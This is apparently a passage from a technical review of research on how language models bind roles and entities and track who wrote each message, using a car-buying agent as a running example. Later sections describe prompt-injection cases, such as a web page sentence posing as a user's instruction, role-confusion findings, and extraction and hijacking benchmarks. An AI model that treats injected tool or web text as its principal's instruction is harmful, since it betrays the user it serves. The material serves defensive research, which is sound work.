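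The 20% does not measure accuracy, because in an unaltered prompt the lexical and reflexive mechanisms can correct a vague position, and the model may answer every question correctly. But the result suggests that if those mechanisms failed and the model relied on position alone, it would often confuse neighboring delegations. When asked who instructed the delegate in the eleventh of twenty delegations, for example, it would often name the principal from the tenth or twelfth. A log would then contain a believable but wrong principal, which is cross-pairing.

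One objection to the reflexive mechanism is that when the model answers "pie" after the intervention, the copied vector may contain the answer itself and not a pointer to it. To check this, the researchers changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the first prompt. At the layer they had used, the model didn't answer "cod", as we would expect if the vector held a pointer, since the first prompt has no "cod" to point to. One layer later, after retrieval, the same intervention did make it answer "cod", which also rules out the possibility that the model never outputs a word absent from its prompt.

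The researchers then combined the three mechanisms in one formula. It gives the entity in group i the score

Yᵢ = positional term + lexical term + reflexive term

The positional term is a bell curve centred on the indicated group, and its width depends on where that group is in the list. The other two terms each add a fixed amount to only one group. The researchers ran 150 interventions on gemma-2-2b-it, a model with 2 billion parameters, for each of the 8,000 (20 × 20 × 20) combinations of the three indicated groups. They fitted the weights to 70% of the combinations and used the other 30% to choose and test the formula.

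The formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's answer probabilities, where 1 means identical. The paper reports this as 95% agreement. A version that used only the exact position scored 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 for giving every group the same probability, because it assigns all the probability to one group, which is often the wrong one. Replacing the bell curve in the full formula with a single exact position lowered its score to about 0.85, so the model's information about position is useful but imprecise.

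Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested all nine of their models, which have 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two of their ten tasks, and tested two of the smaller models on all ten. The similarity of 0.95 comes from one model on one task, although that model and one other showed similar trends on further tasks. The pattern of mechanisms is better supported than that exact number.

The researchers tested longer texts by putting up to 500 tokens of filler between neighbouring groups, about 10,000 in total. The pattern was stable at first, but as filler increased, the lexical mechanism weakened and the model relied more on position, even though the positional information had become less precise. That information almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the very first group. This may help explain why language models often overlook material in the middle of long prompts.

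### Two entities on one token

In the examples so far, each token carried information about its own pair. *Slot Machines* investigates whether a token can also carry information about another entity. The researchers gave Qwen3-32B lists of eight characters, each with one of 15 traits that the description implied but didn't name. They recorded the model's activations at each full stop and trained a probe to identify the traits of all the characters mentioned up to that point.

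The probe could use several *slots*, meaning separate ways of reading the same trait from a vector. Its overall accuracy was 29.7% with one slot and 47.0% with two, compared with about 7% for random guessing. One slot specialised in the character being described and the other in the character described just before it. If Alice comes before Bob, the tokens about Bob contain Bob's trait in the *current-entity slot* and Alice's in the *prior-entity slot*. The two slots read from largely unrelated directions in the activations, which keeps the traits separate.

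The model used the prior-entity slot for some questions and not for others. In a list such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", replacing the activations for Bob's sentence affected the answer to "Who came after Alice?" The slot also helped the model detect whether two neighbouring entities had opposite traits. But replacing the copy of Alice's information on Bob's tokens had almost no effect when the question was whether anyone was tall, or what the tall character's name was. For those questions, the model used Alice's own tokens.

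Here a probe finds a correct binding that does not affect the model's answer. Likewise, if a probe decodes "Ana is the principal" from one of D's tokens, D may still be acting on a different or wrong representation of Ana.

The researchers also had the user and the assistant take turns describing characters. The current-entity and prior-entity slots appeared again, along with a slot for characters the current speaker had described earlier. This slot held the assistant's characters on the assistant's turns and the user's characters on the user's turns. In this form of slot labelling, linking the slot's contents to the user or the assistant also requires knowing whose turn it is. The researchers found no slot that always belonged to the user or the assistant, and no special slot for what either said about themselves. However, the slots beyond the first two varied between model families, so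 other models may not have the current-speaker slot.

A model must store two entities on one token to handle a sentence like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", because "food" is the object of two actions by different people. Each test prompt added a second sentence, "Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks", and the model had to complete a statement about what one of them prepares or consumes. Both people appear with both verbs and both objects, so the answer depends on the combination of name and verb.

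Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance. The abstract describes open-weight models as near chance, but the detailed results are less uniform, and better models within a family always scored higher. A score of up to 75% wouldn't show success, because a model could reach 75% by storing one of the two combinations on each object and guessing the other.

Two control conditions suggest that the shared token causes the difficulty. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where each name comes after the object and can carry its own combination.

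The experiment doesn't show how Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the two models that did best, solve the problem. They might store "Alice prepares" as one unit, use a separate slot for each combination, or store one combination on "food" and the other on the full stop. The models had to answer immediately. A model that can reason in writing first could avoid the problem by splitting the sentence into separate facts. This is a sensible precaution for an agent like D when an instruction gives several parties different tasks.

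### What position secures

The causal mask and position codes let a model represent "Ana instructs D" and "D instructs Ana" differently. In short lists, order also supplies the IDs that link the items in each pair. In longer lists, order only narrows the search, and the model must also use the words themselves to identify the right pair.

Position helps less when bindings change. Suppose Ana first instructs D1 and later replaces it with D2. A model could keep a running list of who works for whom, or it could leave the facts on their original tokens and combine them when asked a question. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested a similar case with texts about the contents of seven boxes. Probes of Llama-3.1-70B found no consistent record of all the boxes in the final token's residual stream. The information could be there in a form the probes can't read, but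 the result fits the second possibility. An agent might then retrieve "Ana instructs D1" correctly and overlook the later sentence that cancels it. Repeating the current delegations near the end of the prompt should help, because the model would no longer have to combine the facts.

In a chain of delegation such as "Ana instructs D. D instructs D2", D belongs to two pairs, as the one instructed in the first and the instructor in the second. Searching for the pair that contains D finds both, so to answer "Whom does D instruct?" the model has to know which role D has in each. Neither "first pair" nor "the pair with D" contains that information. The experiments in *Mixing Mechanisms* avoided this situation by using each entity only once, and most of the other tasks used different types of words for the two roles.

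## Do language models tell the doer from the one acted on?

In "the lawyer saved the author", either person could plausibly have saved the other, and only the grammar shows who did. Such *reversible* sentences are the strictest test of whether a language model can tell the doer from the one acted on. In "the ball was kicked by the boy", a model could ignore the grammar and still get the roles right, because balls don't kick boys.

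Earlier studies found role information inside language models, but many used ordinary text, in which plausibility often reveals the roles. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) instead used reversible sentences, which remain plausible when the doer and the one acted on are swapped. "D instructs C" is also reversible, since either program could instruct the other.

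### Similar grammar or similar meaning

The researchers wrote 94 base sentences and four variants of each. For "The lawyer saved the author", the variants were:

| Variant | Roles | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Near-synonyms | Same | The attorney rescued the writer |
| Passive | Same | The author was saved by the lawyer |
| Swapped | Reversed | The author saved the lawyer |
| Near-synonyms, swapped and passive | Reversed | The attorney was rescued by the writer |

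The relevant comparison is between the passive and swapped variants. Both keep the nouns and verb of the base sentence, but only the passive describes the same event.

The study covered four small or older models trained only to predict words: BERT and GPT-2 Small, with just over 100 million parameters each, and versions of Llama 2 and Persimmon, with 7 billion and 8 billion respectively. The researchers represented each sentence by the vector of a single token, usually the full stop, and measured how similar the vectors were. In all four models, the base sentence was closer to the swapped variant than to the passive one. The researchers estimate that this holds for 95 to 100% of sentence sets in BERT and 77 to 91% in Llama 2, where the effect was weakest.

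People showed the opposite pattern. The 117 participants rated the passive variant about as similar to the base sentence as the near-synonym variant. They rated the swapped variant about as different from the base sentence as the variant that changed everything.

The models could still contain role information despite this result. Suppose a vector has 100 equally important entries, of which ten depend on the grammar and two on the roles. Changing the grammar would then move the vector more than swapping the roles, but the two role entries could still be used to determine who saved whom.

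The researchers looked for such entries in a second experiment. With only active and passive sentences, a classifier could succeed by checking the order of the nouns and the presence of "by", without using the roles. The researchers therefore used twelve constructions, including "It was the woman who the man gave the milk to", and 50 sets of words, for 1,200 sentences in all. They trained the classifier to tell whether the roles in two sentences matched, using ten constructions for training and the other two for testing, and repeated this for all 66 ways of choosing the two test constructions.

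The classifier was mostly less than 60% accurate when it used the models' hidden units (the individual numbers in their internal vectors), where guessing gives 50%. The best layer, in GPT-2, averaged between 59% and 67%. But its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which two constructions were held out, so the classifier had probably learned more about particular constructions than about roles.

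Attention weights worked much better. Each layer of a transformer runs several parallel attention operations called *heads*, and BERT has 144 in total. The classifier was 79% accurate when it used ten of one head's weights between the main words, and its accuracy barely depended on how much the two constructions differed. In most constructions, the attention weight from the verb to the doer was higher than from the verb to the one acted on, regardless of word order.

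About 70% of participants rated pairs with matching roles as more similar than pairs with reversed roles. BERT's 79% doesn't show that it tracks roles better than people do, because nobody had asked the participants about roles, and 79% is the score of the best of 144 heads. The method also needs attention that runs both forwards and backwards, which only BERT has, so it is unknown whether the other three models have such heads. It is also unknown whether BERT uses this head, since the researchers didn't switch it off.

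### The part that reads as words

A monitor for D would ideally read roles from D's internal state in plain words. In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues proposed a way to do this using a small part of the residual stream, which they call the *verbalizable workspace*. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they find the direction in the residual stream that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that word. A monitor can then approximate the current vector as a sum of a few of these directions and list the words they correspond to.

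Such a list has no order, so it can't by itself show who plans to deceive whom. Gurnee and colleagues left open whether the workspace also records roles. Dawlah and colleagues tested this on three models with 2,400 sentences about a doctor and a nurse, a teacher and a student, or a driver and a passenger. Each person appeared in both roles and both positions, so position alone couldn't indicate the role.

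They trained probes on the vector at the end of the sentence. The table shows the probes' accuracy on word pairs they had trained on:

| Source | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Residual stream without the workspace | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random subspace | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| Workspace | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

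The workspace sample had only 16 directions, while the residual stream has thousands of dimensions, so some loss of accuracy was inevitable. The random subspace is a fairer comparison because it also has 16 dimensions, and it did slightly better than the workspace sample. The researchers also tried probes that can multiply entries together, in case the workspace stores roles in something like a tensor product, but the random subspace still did better.

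Probes of the whole residual stream scored nearly perfectly, but they transferred poorly to new words. A probe trained on two word pairs and tested on the third was only about 28% accurate at the end of the sentence. That is far below 50%, so the probe usually had the roles backwards, which the paper attributes to the test's set-up. At the person's own token, probes of the whole stream scored 59 to 64% on new pairs, and probes of the workspace scored 51 to 52%.

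The models clearly distinguish a doctor who treats from a doctor who receives treatment, but these results are only weak evidence of a general signal for "doer". A model with a separate feature for each combination, like Fodor and Pylyshyn's John-subject, could produce the same scores. McCoy and colleagues' tests on withheld pairs are better evidence that models reuse roles across fillers.

### Changing the answer without changing the roles

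To find out what the models use, Dawlah and colleagues changed the activations and asked "Who treated someone?" They compared the probabilities of the two possible answers using *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of one probability divided by the other. The log-odds are positive when the model favours "doctor" and negative when it favours "lawyer". Without any changes, one example gave these results:

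| Sentence | Doctor | Lawyer | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | 99.4% | 0.02% | +8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | 99.5% | 0.02% | +8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | 26.7% | 72.6% | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | 8.5% | 90.9% | −2.38 |

The model gives higher odds to the right person each time. Its log-odds average 8.56 when the doctor is the doer and −1.69 when the doctor is the one acted on, a gap of 10.25.

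The researchers then added a vector that pushes the model towards answering "doctor". If the vector only makes that answer more likely, all four log-odds should rise by about the same amount, leaving the gap unchanged. If it makes the model treat the doctor as the doer, it should mainly raise the log-odds for the last two sentences and shrink the gap, because the doctor is already the doer in the first two.

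In Gemma-3-12B, pushes in opposite directions changed the log-odds by +0.94 and −0.99, while a random push of the same size changed them by −0.01. But the effect on the gap was no larger than that of a control push, which used the direction for someone who wasn't in the sentence. The same was true in Gemma-3-27B-IT, even with a push four times as strong. In Qwen, the push didn't consistently steer the answers in either direction.

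The push therefore changed what two of the models reported without a detectable effect on who they treated as the doer. The evidence on the doer is weaker because a check failed. The researchers also swapped two people's workspace components, such as the doctor's and the nurse's, which should have made the model name the other person. They had required the probability to change by at least 5 percentage points, but the largest change was about 0.5 points. Since the edits were too weak to make the model name the other person, they may also have been too weak to reverse the two people's roles.

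Another experiment removed the ten most active workspace directions and compared how much the model's preference for the right answer fell on two questions, one about roles and one about which person fitted a professional description. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing the directions at the person's token reduced this preference by 27.5 percentage points more on the role question than on the profession question, while removing a random subspace reduced it by 0.6 points more. Removing the workspace directions also lowered the model's accuracy about roles from 99.0% to 74.0%. Other versions of the workspace method gave similar results, but removing the directions at the end of the sentence had no effect.

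The paper reports this damage in one model of three. Qwen showed almost none (1.4 points), even though the edit was about five times as large as the random one. Gemma-3-12B lost an extra 27.3 points at the person's token, compared with 10.1 for a random subspace, but the researchers discounted this result because the model's initial accuracy on the two questions wasn't close enough for a fair comparison. The Gemma result is therefore inconclusive and shouldn't count as evidence that the workspace is irrelevant to roles in that model.

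The damage in Gemma-3-27B-IT may be consistent with the probe results, because the workspace might hold information about the noun that the model needs to assign roles, without holding the role itself. Gemma-3-27B-IT is also the only one of the three models trained to follow instructions, so the experiment can't show whether the damage depends on that training, on the model's size or on something else.

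### The reversal curse

All these tests put the sentence in the prompt. Models have a different problem when recalling facts from training. A model that has learned "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" often can't complete "Mary Stone's husband is". Berglund and colleagues named this failure the *reversal curse* in 2023.

It is almost the opposite of permutation ambiguity, because the model behaves as if two descriptions of one fact were unrelated. In the car purchase, a model trained on "Ana's delegate is D" might fail to complete "D's principal is".

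Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suggest that the model fails to connect two representations of the same person. When Mary's name is in the question, the lower layers build a representation of her from the name. When her name is the answer, the upper layers build a representation from which the model predicts the name. Ordinary training doesn't force these two representations to match, so what the model learned about Mary as the answer may not help when she is in the question.

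Their first piece of evidence is that transformers can learn reversal when each entity is represented by a single vector instead of a name. They trained models on many facts in both directions and on facts about other entities in one direction only, then tested the models on the reverse of the one-direction facts. The average ranking score on these reverse facts was between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect. When they gave the entities two-token names, like a first name and a surname, and trained standard models to predict those names, accuracy was 0.0% in every design they tried.

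Wang and Sun also think that similar names interfere with each other during training. Let α and β be the activations that two names produce in a layer's hidden units, and let gₐ and g_b be the gradients for the two people, which show how the training error depends on each person's vector. If the activations stay fixed, one training step of size η changes the first person's vector by

−η(‖α‖² gₐ + (α · β) g_b)

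If α is (1, 1, 0) and β is (0, 1, 1), then ‖α‖² is 2 and α · β is 1. The first person's vector therefore gets two parts of its own correction and one part of the correction meant for the other person. If α and β did not overlap, it would get none of the other person's correction.

The remedy has two parts. The first trains the model to predict the internal representation it forms when it reads a person's name, instead of the name itself, so that the person has the same representation in the question and in the answer. This made reversal possible, but performance fell in deeper models and when more people shared a first name or surname. The second part is a memory layer that in effect gives each name its own vector, which removes the overlap between names and improved the results considerably. Standard models with memory layers still failed, so the mismatch between a person's representations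 in the question and in the answer seems to be the main obstacle.

These experiments show that matching representations can produce reversal in small models with artificial names, but are weaker evidence that a mismatch causes the failure in large models trained on ordinary text. Wang and Sun acknowledge that their design depends on knowing where the model represents each person, and that the memory layer relies on each person having only one name. If Ana also appeared in the data as "the buyer", the layer would store her twice.

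#### Rival explanations

Alternatively, a model may have learned inverse relations but still depend on word order. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on invented family facts, such as "A is the father of B". Answering "Who is the son of A?" depends on "son" being the inverse of "father", but A still comes before B. "Who is the father of B?" asks for the stated relation, but B now comes before A. In a favourable set-up, accuracy exceeded 95% on inverse questions in the original order but peaked at about 50% on stated facts in reverse order. Accuracy fell similarly for symmetric relations such as "friend", which have no separate inverse to learn. When the training text gave people's jobs in both orders, the gap nearly disappeared.

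This is strong evidence against the idea that these models don't understand inverse relations. But it fits Wang and Sun's explanation, because to answer a question in reverse order, the model must produce a name it has mostly seen at the start of the fact.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, attribute the reversal curse to the solution that gradient descent, the usual training method, reaches. They prove that in a simplified one-layer transformer, training on facts in one direction leaves all candidate answers to a reverse question with the same score. Adding statements such as "The name of Bob is Bob" changes the solution enough to favour the right answer. For a real model with 1 billion parameters, they had to use a roundabout version, "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". Accuracy on reverse questions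 rose from near zero to about 50%. It was almost 100% for names of one token but only 10% for names of three, so how a model assembles a name from its parts seems to matter.

The most direct challenge to Wang and Sun comes from training models to fill in hidden words. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that this produced correct reversals in 60 to 100% of cases with one method and 17 to 99.5% with another, across three datasets. Accuracy fell to 0% when they never hid the first entity, so the models needed practice in predicting it. Yet the models seem to have stored the fact and its reverse separately, since the internal representations of the two remained far apart and a simple classifier detected no consistent step from one to the other.

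A model can therefore answer in both directions without a single representation of the fact. Wang and Sun think such training avoids the problem instead of solving it, which is reasonable if the aim is a model that works out the reverse by itself. If a developer only needs correct answers, two stored copies may be enough, as long as the developer updates both when the fact changes.

Hidden-word training doesn't always prevent reversal failures either. *Masked diffusion models* are language models that learn to restore hidden words anywhere in a text. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) shows for a one-layer version that training in one direction can help in the other because both use the same stored links between tokens. But larger diffusion models still have reversal failures, and *DiffER* (2026) identifies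 causes. One is that hiding only "New" in "New York" lets the model guess the missing word from "York" without learning anything about the city.

The reversal curse affects D less if the relevant facts are in its prompt, since language models can usually use facts in a prompt more flexibly than facts from training. A dealership that trains C on its delegation records should include each record in both orders.

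### Information present, used and reported

Denning and colleagues could barely find roles in hidden units, while Dawlah and colleagues recovered them with about 98% accuracy. The second study used larger and newer models, but its test was also easier. Suppose one entry in a sentence's vector is +1 when the man is the doer and −1 when the woman is. A probe applied to one sentence needs only the sign of that entry. Denning and colleagues gave their classifier the difference between two sentences' vectors, where the same entry is 0 if the roles match and either +2 or −2 if they don't. A linear classifier has a single cut-off, so it can't separate 0 from both +2 and −2 unless the order of the sentences in each pair fixes the sign. The classifier also had to use one rule for 50 sets of words and for constructions it hadn't been trained on. The hidden units may therefore still encode roles, but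 in a way that is specific to particular words.

A model can also contain information that does not appear in its answer. Before any intervention, Qwen named the right person in 79.0% of cases, while the probe recovered the role in 98.9%. For Gemma-3-12B, the figures were 88.3% and 97.5%. Neither model had been trained to follow instructions, which may have made answering harder. Gemma-3-27B-IT, which had this training, named the right person in 99.0% of cases, and the probe recovered the role in 97.8%.

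The reversal curse involves a similar gap in memory. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) distinguishes whether a fact is available in a model from whether a particular question can retrieve it. A model that can complete "Tom Smith's wife is" with "Mary" has the fact available, even if asking who Mary's husband is doesn't retrieve it.

A correct answer isn't enough to show which roles a model uses when it acts, because the steering experiments changed answers without detectably changing role assignment. So asking D "Who is your principal?" tests only what it reports. A better test would give D the same request twice, once from Ana and once from C, and check whether it carries out only Ana's.

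## How models represent who wrote a piece of text

To carry out Ana's requests and treat C's only as offers, D has to keep track of who wrote each message. The software around D's language model joins the messages into one stream of tokens, following a *chat template*, before passing them to the model. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the template for Llama 3, which begins with a marker for the start of the text. Each message has a header containing an opening marker, the source role as a word such as "system" or "user", and a closing marker. The header is followed by the message and a marker that ends the turn. The stream ends with an empty assistant turn, which the model fills with its reply.

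The label identifying a message's writer takes up only a few tokens, while the message may run to thousands. For a word deep inside a long message, the model has to use attention to retrieve the writer from the label or infer the writer from the wording. Suppose Ana writes "Close the deal today" and C writes "Wait until Friday". Without labels, the text would also fit the case where C wrote the first message and Ana the second.

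### The source of a text and the roles it describes

Suppose D opens the dealership's web page and finds the sentence "The user instructs you to accept the listed price." The source role is tool, because the page reached D through a tool, but the sentence describes the user instructing D. A model can correctly identify who instructs whom in the sentence and still mistake the sentence for a message from the user. Experiments on doers and undergoers can't detect this mistake, because they test only the roles a sentence describes.

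Knowing a text's source isn't enough to decide how to treat it either. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of an email that reaches an assistant through a tool. The email is only content to process in one context, but in another the same words amount to a directive to share project details, which the system prompt forbids. And if Ana tells D to follow the delivery instructions in the seller's email, D should follow them because Ana has authorised it.

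### The instruction hierarchy

The template supplies the labels, and further training teaches the model how much authority each one carries. Wallace and others (2024) proposed the *instruction hierarchy*, which ranks system messages above user messages and user messages above tool output. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2025) describes the usual training method. Developers rank the sources, collect examples in which lower-ranking text contains an instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranking one, mark the rank of each part of the input, and train the model to follow the higher-ranking instruction.

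Developers still use this approach. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites GPT-5's system card, which describes a chain of command among sources. Newer research versions have more ranks. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five: the platform's rules, the developer's system prompt, settings for the individual user, the user's message, and data or tool output. The model should follow both instructions if they are compatible and the higher-ranking one if they conflict. Five ranks form 10 pairs, and the model has to handle each pair correctly.

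*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) gives each instruction a numerical rank, so one message can contain instructions of several ranks. Only the order of the numbers should matter, so 82, 61 and 40 should have the same effect as 3, 2 and 1. In the tests, however, the models' behaviour depended on the exact numbers.

All these schemes rank channels or passages. They don't identify Ana as the user, which D would need for loyalty to its principal.

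### Shortcuts in place of the label

A model trained this way may resist harmful instructions in user messages without using the label. In ordinary training and test data, such instructions appear only in lower-ranking text, so a model can succeed by learning what they look like. To check for this, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, gave GPT-3.5 system prompts that told it to refuse certain requests. They added a sentence lifting the restriction to either the user's message or the system prompt. A model that uses the label should ignore the sentence in the user's message and give it more weight in the system prompt.

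The original GPT-3.5 refused 100% of the time in the first case and 74% in the second. After training on instruction hierarchy data, it refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time, so where the sentence came from made almost no difference.

To find out what models learn instead, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the user message could be read as either data or a request. For example, the system prompt asked the model to classify a question as fact, opinion or hypothetical, and the user wrote "What if humans could live forever?" The correct response was "Hypothetical", rather than an answer to the question. The researchers then tested the model on adversarial inputs unlike anything in the training data.

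The first shortcut was the type of task. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the model's output stayed largely the same. It had learned to carry out certain kinds of task, such as grammar checks, wherever they appeared. Adding swapped examples to the training data, with the correct response to each, reduced this problem considerably.

The retrained model also relied on a second shortcut, closeness to the start of the prompt. When the researchers put a few general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" before the main system instruction, the success rate on one password-checking test fell from 100% to below 50%. The same sentences had much less effect when placed after the instruction. To test distance alone, the researchers inserted empty tokens and, in a separate test, changed only the tokens' position numbers. In both cases, the farther the system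 instruction was from the start of the prompt, the less the model treated it as an instruction.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to leave a gap in the position numbers between the system and user messages. If the last system token has position 8, the first user token would normally have position 9. With a gap of 512, it has position 521, and the order within each message stays the same. The table shows how often Llama resisted each kind of adversarial input:

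| Test | Before training | First training set | With swapped examples | First training set with position gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 10% | 90% | 94% | 85% |
| Gandalf Ignore | 0% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| TensorTrust Extraction | 4% | 33% | 96% | 62% |
| TensorTrust Hijacking | 4% | 33% | 72% | 37% |

On the first training set, the gap helped in three out of four tests, but less than the swapped examples did. It helped most against the second shortcut. When the researchers combined the gap with swapped examples, both Llama and Gemma resisted all four kinds of input better than with standard training. Llama's accuracy on ordinary password checks was slightly lower with the gap, at 96 to 97%, compared with 98% without it.

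A gap separates two pieces of text but leaves some slot labelling to solve, because the model still has to learn that the first piece is the system message. This works for one system message followed by one user message, the only arrangement the researchers tested. D's prompt would alternate between Ana, C and various tools, so boundaries between messages wouldn't be enough to identify the source of each one.

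### Role probes

A model's output doesn't always show whether the model failed to track who wrote a piece of text or tracked it but didn't use it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for this information in the model's internal activations. They put the same passages of ordinary web text under each of five labels: system, user, assistant, tool, and a label that many newer models use for their own reasoning before an answer. They then trained one probe per layer to identify the label from a token's activations. Because the passages were the same under every label, the probes couldn't succeed by learning that users ask questions or that reasoning sounds analytical.

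Next they applied a probe from the middle layers of gpt-oss-20b to a short conversation about gardening. The passages containing the model's own reasoning received these average scores:

| Labels in the conversation | Probability of "reasoning" |
|---|---|
| Correct labels | 85% |
| No labels | 83% |
| Everything labelled as user text | 85% |

In the last condition, the same passages scored only 2% as user text. The probe was responding almost entirely to style, even though it had been trained only on the effects of labels.

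A larger test used 200 real conversations and four models. Text written by users scored 76 to 88% as user text even when the researchers labelled it as tool output, and its tool score never exceeded 20%. Changing the label still had some effect. In one model, it lowered the user score from 99.7% to 87.6% and raised the tool score from 0 to 9.3%. Plain statements about who wrote a passage also shifted the scores. Position mattered most for system text. The system score fell steadily with distance from the start, and inserting system labels made no difference, which fits Wang and colleagues' second shortcut.

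Ye and colleagues conclude that style outweighs the label when the two conflict. In their tests, attacks that exploit this confusion succeeded more often when the probes assigned the injected text to the wrong source.

Their further claim that the boundary between roles doesn't exist inside the model is too strong. Suppose a reasoning label sets two entries in the activations to +1, a user label sets both to −1, and a reasoning style adds 5 to the first entry only. A probe trained on text without that style could classify text by adding the two entries. For reasoning-style text under a user label, the entries are 4 and −1, so the sum is 3 and the probe classifies the text as reasoning. But the second entry still records the user label, and a later layer could use it. The high scores show that style and labels affect some of the same directions in the activations, but they don't show whether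 other directions still encode the label.

### Marking every token

If style is a stronger signal than a distant header, one remedy is to mark the source on every token. Wu and colleagues do this with *segment embeddings*. A model normally starts by looking up a vector for each token, and their method adds a learned vector for the source:

input vector = token vector + source vector

Four source vectors of 4,096 numbers each add only 16,384 parameters to a model that has billions. Someone who writes a web page can imitate the words in a header but can't choose which source vector the software adds. Wu and colleagues report that average resistance to attacks rose by up to 15.75% on one benchmark and 18.68% on another, with no loss in general instruction following.

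*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) divides the vector of each data token into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so (x, y) becomes (−y, x). If the word "send" has the vector (3, 1) in an instruction, it has the vector (−1, 3) in data. The two vectors have the same length and a dot product of 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. The rotation adds no parameters, but the model still needs fine-tuning to use the rotated vectors.

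To measure the effect, the researchers placed an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. The *separation score* counts only the instructions that a model carries out in the instruction part, and is the share of those that it ignores in the data part. A model that carries out 80 instructions in the instruction part and ignores 60 of those 80 in the data part scores 75%. Compared with models that used special markers and an explanatory prompt, rotation raised the score by 12.3 percentage points (Llama 2 7B) to 44.1 points (Mistral 7B). General performance stayed about the same, except that Mistral carried out fewer legitimate instructions on one of two measures.

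Rotation also made several kinds of attack less successful, even though the training data contained no attacks. On one benchmark of instructions hidden in text, the attacks' average success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, but it didn't change on another benchmark, RuLES. Segment embeddings gave no consistent improvement here. In earlier work, Wu and colleagues reported gains from them even without attacks in the training data, so the absence of attacks doesn't fully explain the difference.

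One possible reason is that the source vector fades as the model processes the text. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes could distinguish instructions from data perfectly at the input with either segment embeddings or rotation. In later layers, accuracy with segment embeddings fell to about the level of a standard model, while accuracy with rotation remained higher.

Kariyappa and Suh therefore add a separate source vector at every layer. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with three ranks, this takes (32 + 1) × 3 × 4,096 = 405,504 parameters, an increase of about 0.005%. Simple attacks almost never succeeded against any of the methods after training. The table shows the success rates of stronger attacks that a program had optimised using the model's internals, after the more effective of two training methods:

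| Model | Special markers | Source vector at the input | Source vector at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |

Marking every layer gave the best result each time. In the abstract, the improvement over earlier methods is 1.6 to 9.2 times, but in the last row it is only about 1.4 times (4.0 / 2.8). The main performance loss was a 4.2% drop for Llama-3.1-8B under the other training method.

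All three methods require access to the model's weights, as well as software that records where each piece of text came from. The experiments covered only single exchanges, so they don't show how well the marks work in a long negotiation.

### A label can be present without being used

The probes of Llama 3.1 8B showed that standard models also distinguish instructions from data after several layers, yet these models still carry out instructions in data. To check that the rotated vectors affect behaviour, Zverev and colleagues left the vectors of an instruction hidden in the data unrotated, like those of ordinary instructions. The words and their position stayed the same, but the model carried out the hidden instruction almost twice as often, so it was relying at least partly on the rotation.

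In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar mark in 25 unmodified open models. They put the same neutral text in an assistant, user or system message and compared the resulting activations. In 13 models, the activations for the assistant version were distinct from those for the other two. Like the current-speaker slot in Qwen3-32B, this mark is relative to the speaker, separating the model's own messages from everyone else's.

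The researchers also asked each model who had written the message. Seven of the 13 answered "you" clearly more often for the assistant version than for the others. The other six had the mark but didn't report it, and no model reported its own messages without the mark.

An intervention tested whether the answers depended on the mark. In six of the seven models, replacing the activations' values along a few directions with those from the user version reduced the "you" answers to at most 7%. In a number-guessing game, a message announced that its writer would choose the secret number, so the model's role depended on whether it had written the message. The same edits changed which role the model took in the models that could play the game reliably, although they were not asked who wrote the message.

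One of these models was gpt-oss-20b, the model in the gardening example. The results are compatible because Li and colleagues used neutral text, in which style doesn't conflict with the label. A model can use the label in such text and still follow style when the two conflict.

The mark sometimes comes from other parts of the chat template rather than the source role. The template for Qwen3.8-27B adds an empty reasoning block to the assistant's earlier messages. Removing this block lowered the model's probability of answering "you" without first reasoning from 79% to 10%. A small change to the template could therefore make a model fail to recognize its own messages.

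*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found a comparable gap when models judged whether a human or an AI had written a German text. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers often ranked them the wrong way round. The prompts did not label who wrote each text, so the result concerns writing style rather than source roles. The paper also shows that training can change how a model uses information it already represents. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts to the training data improved answers about newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them for chat messages.

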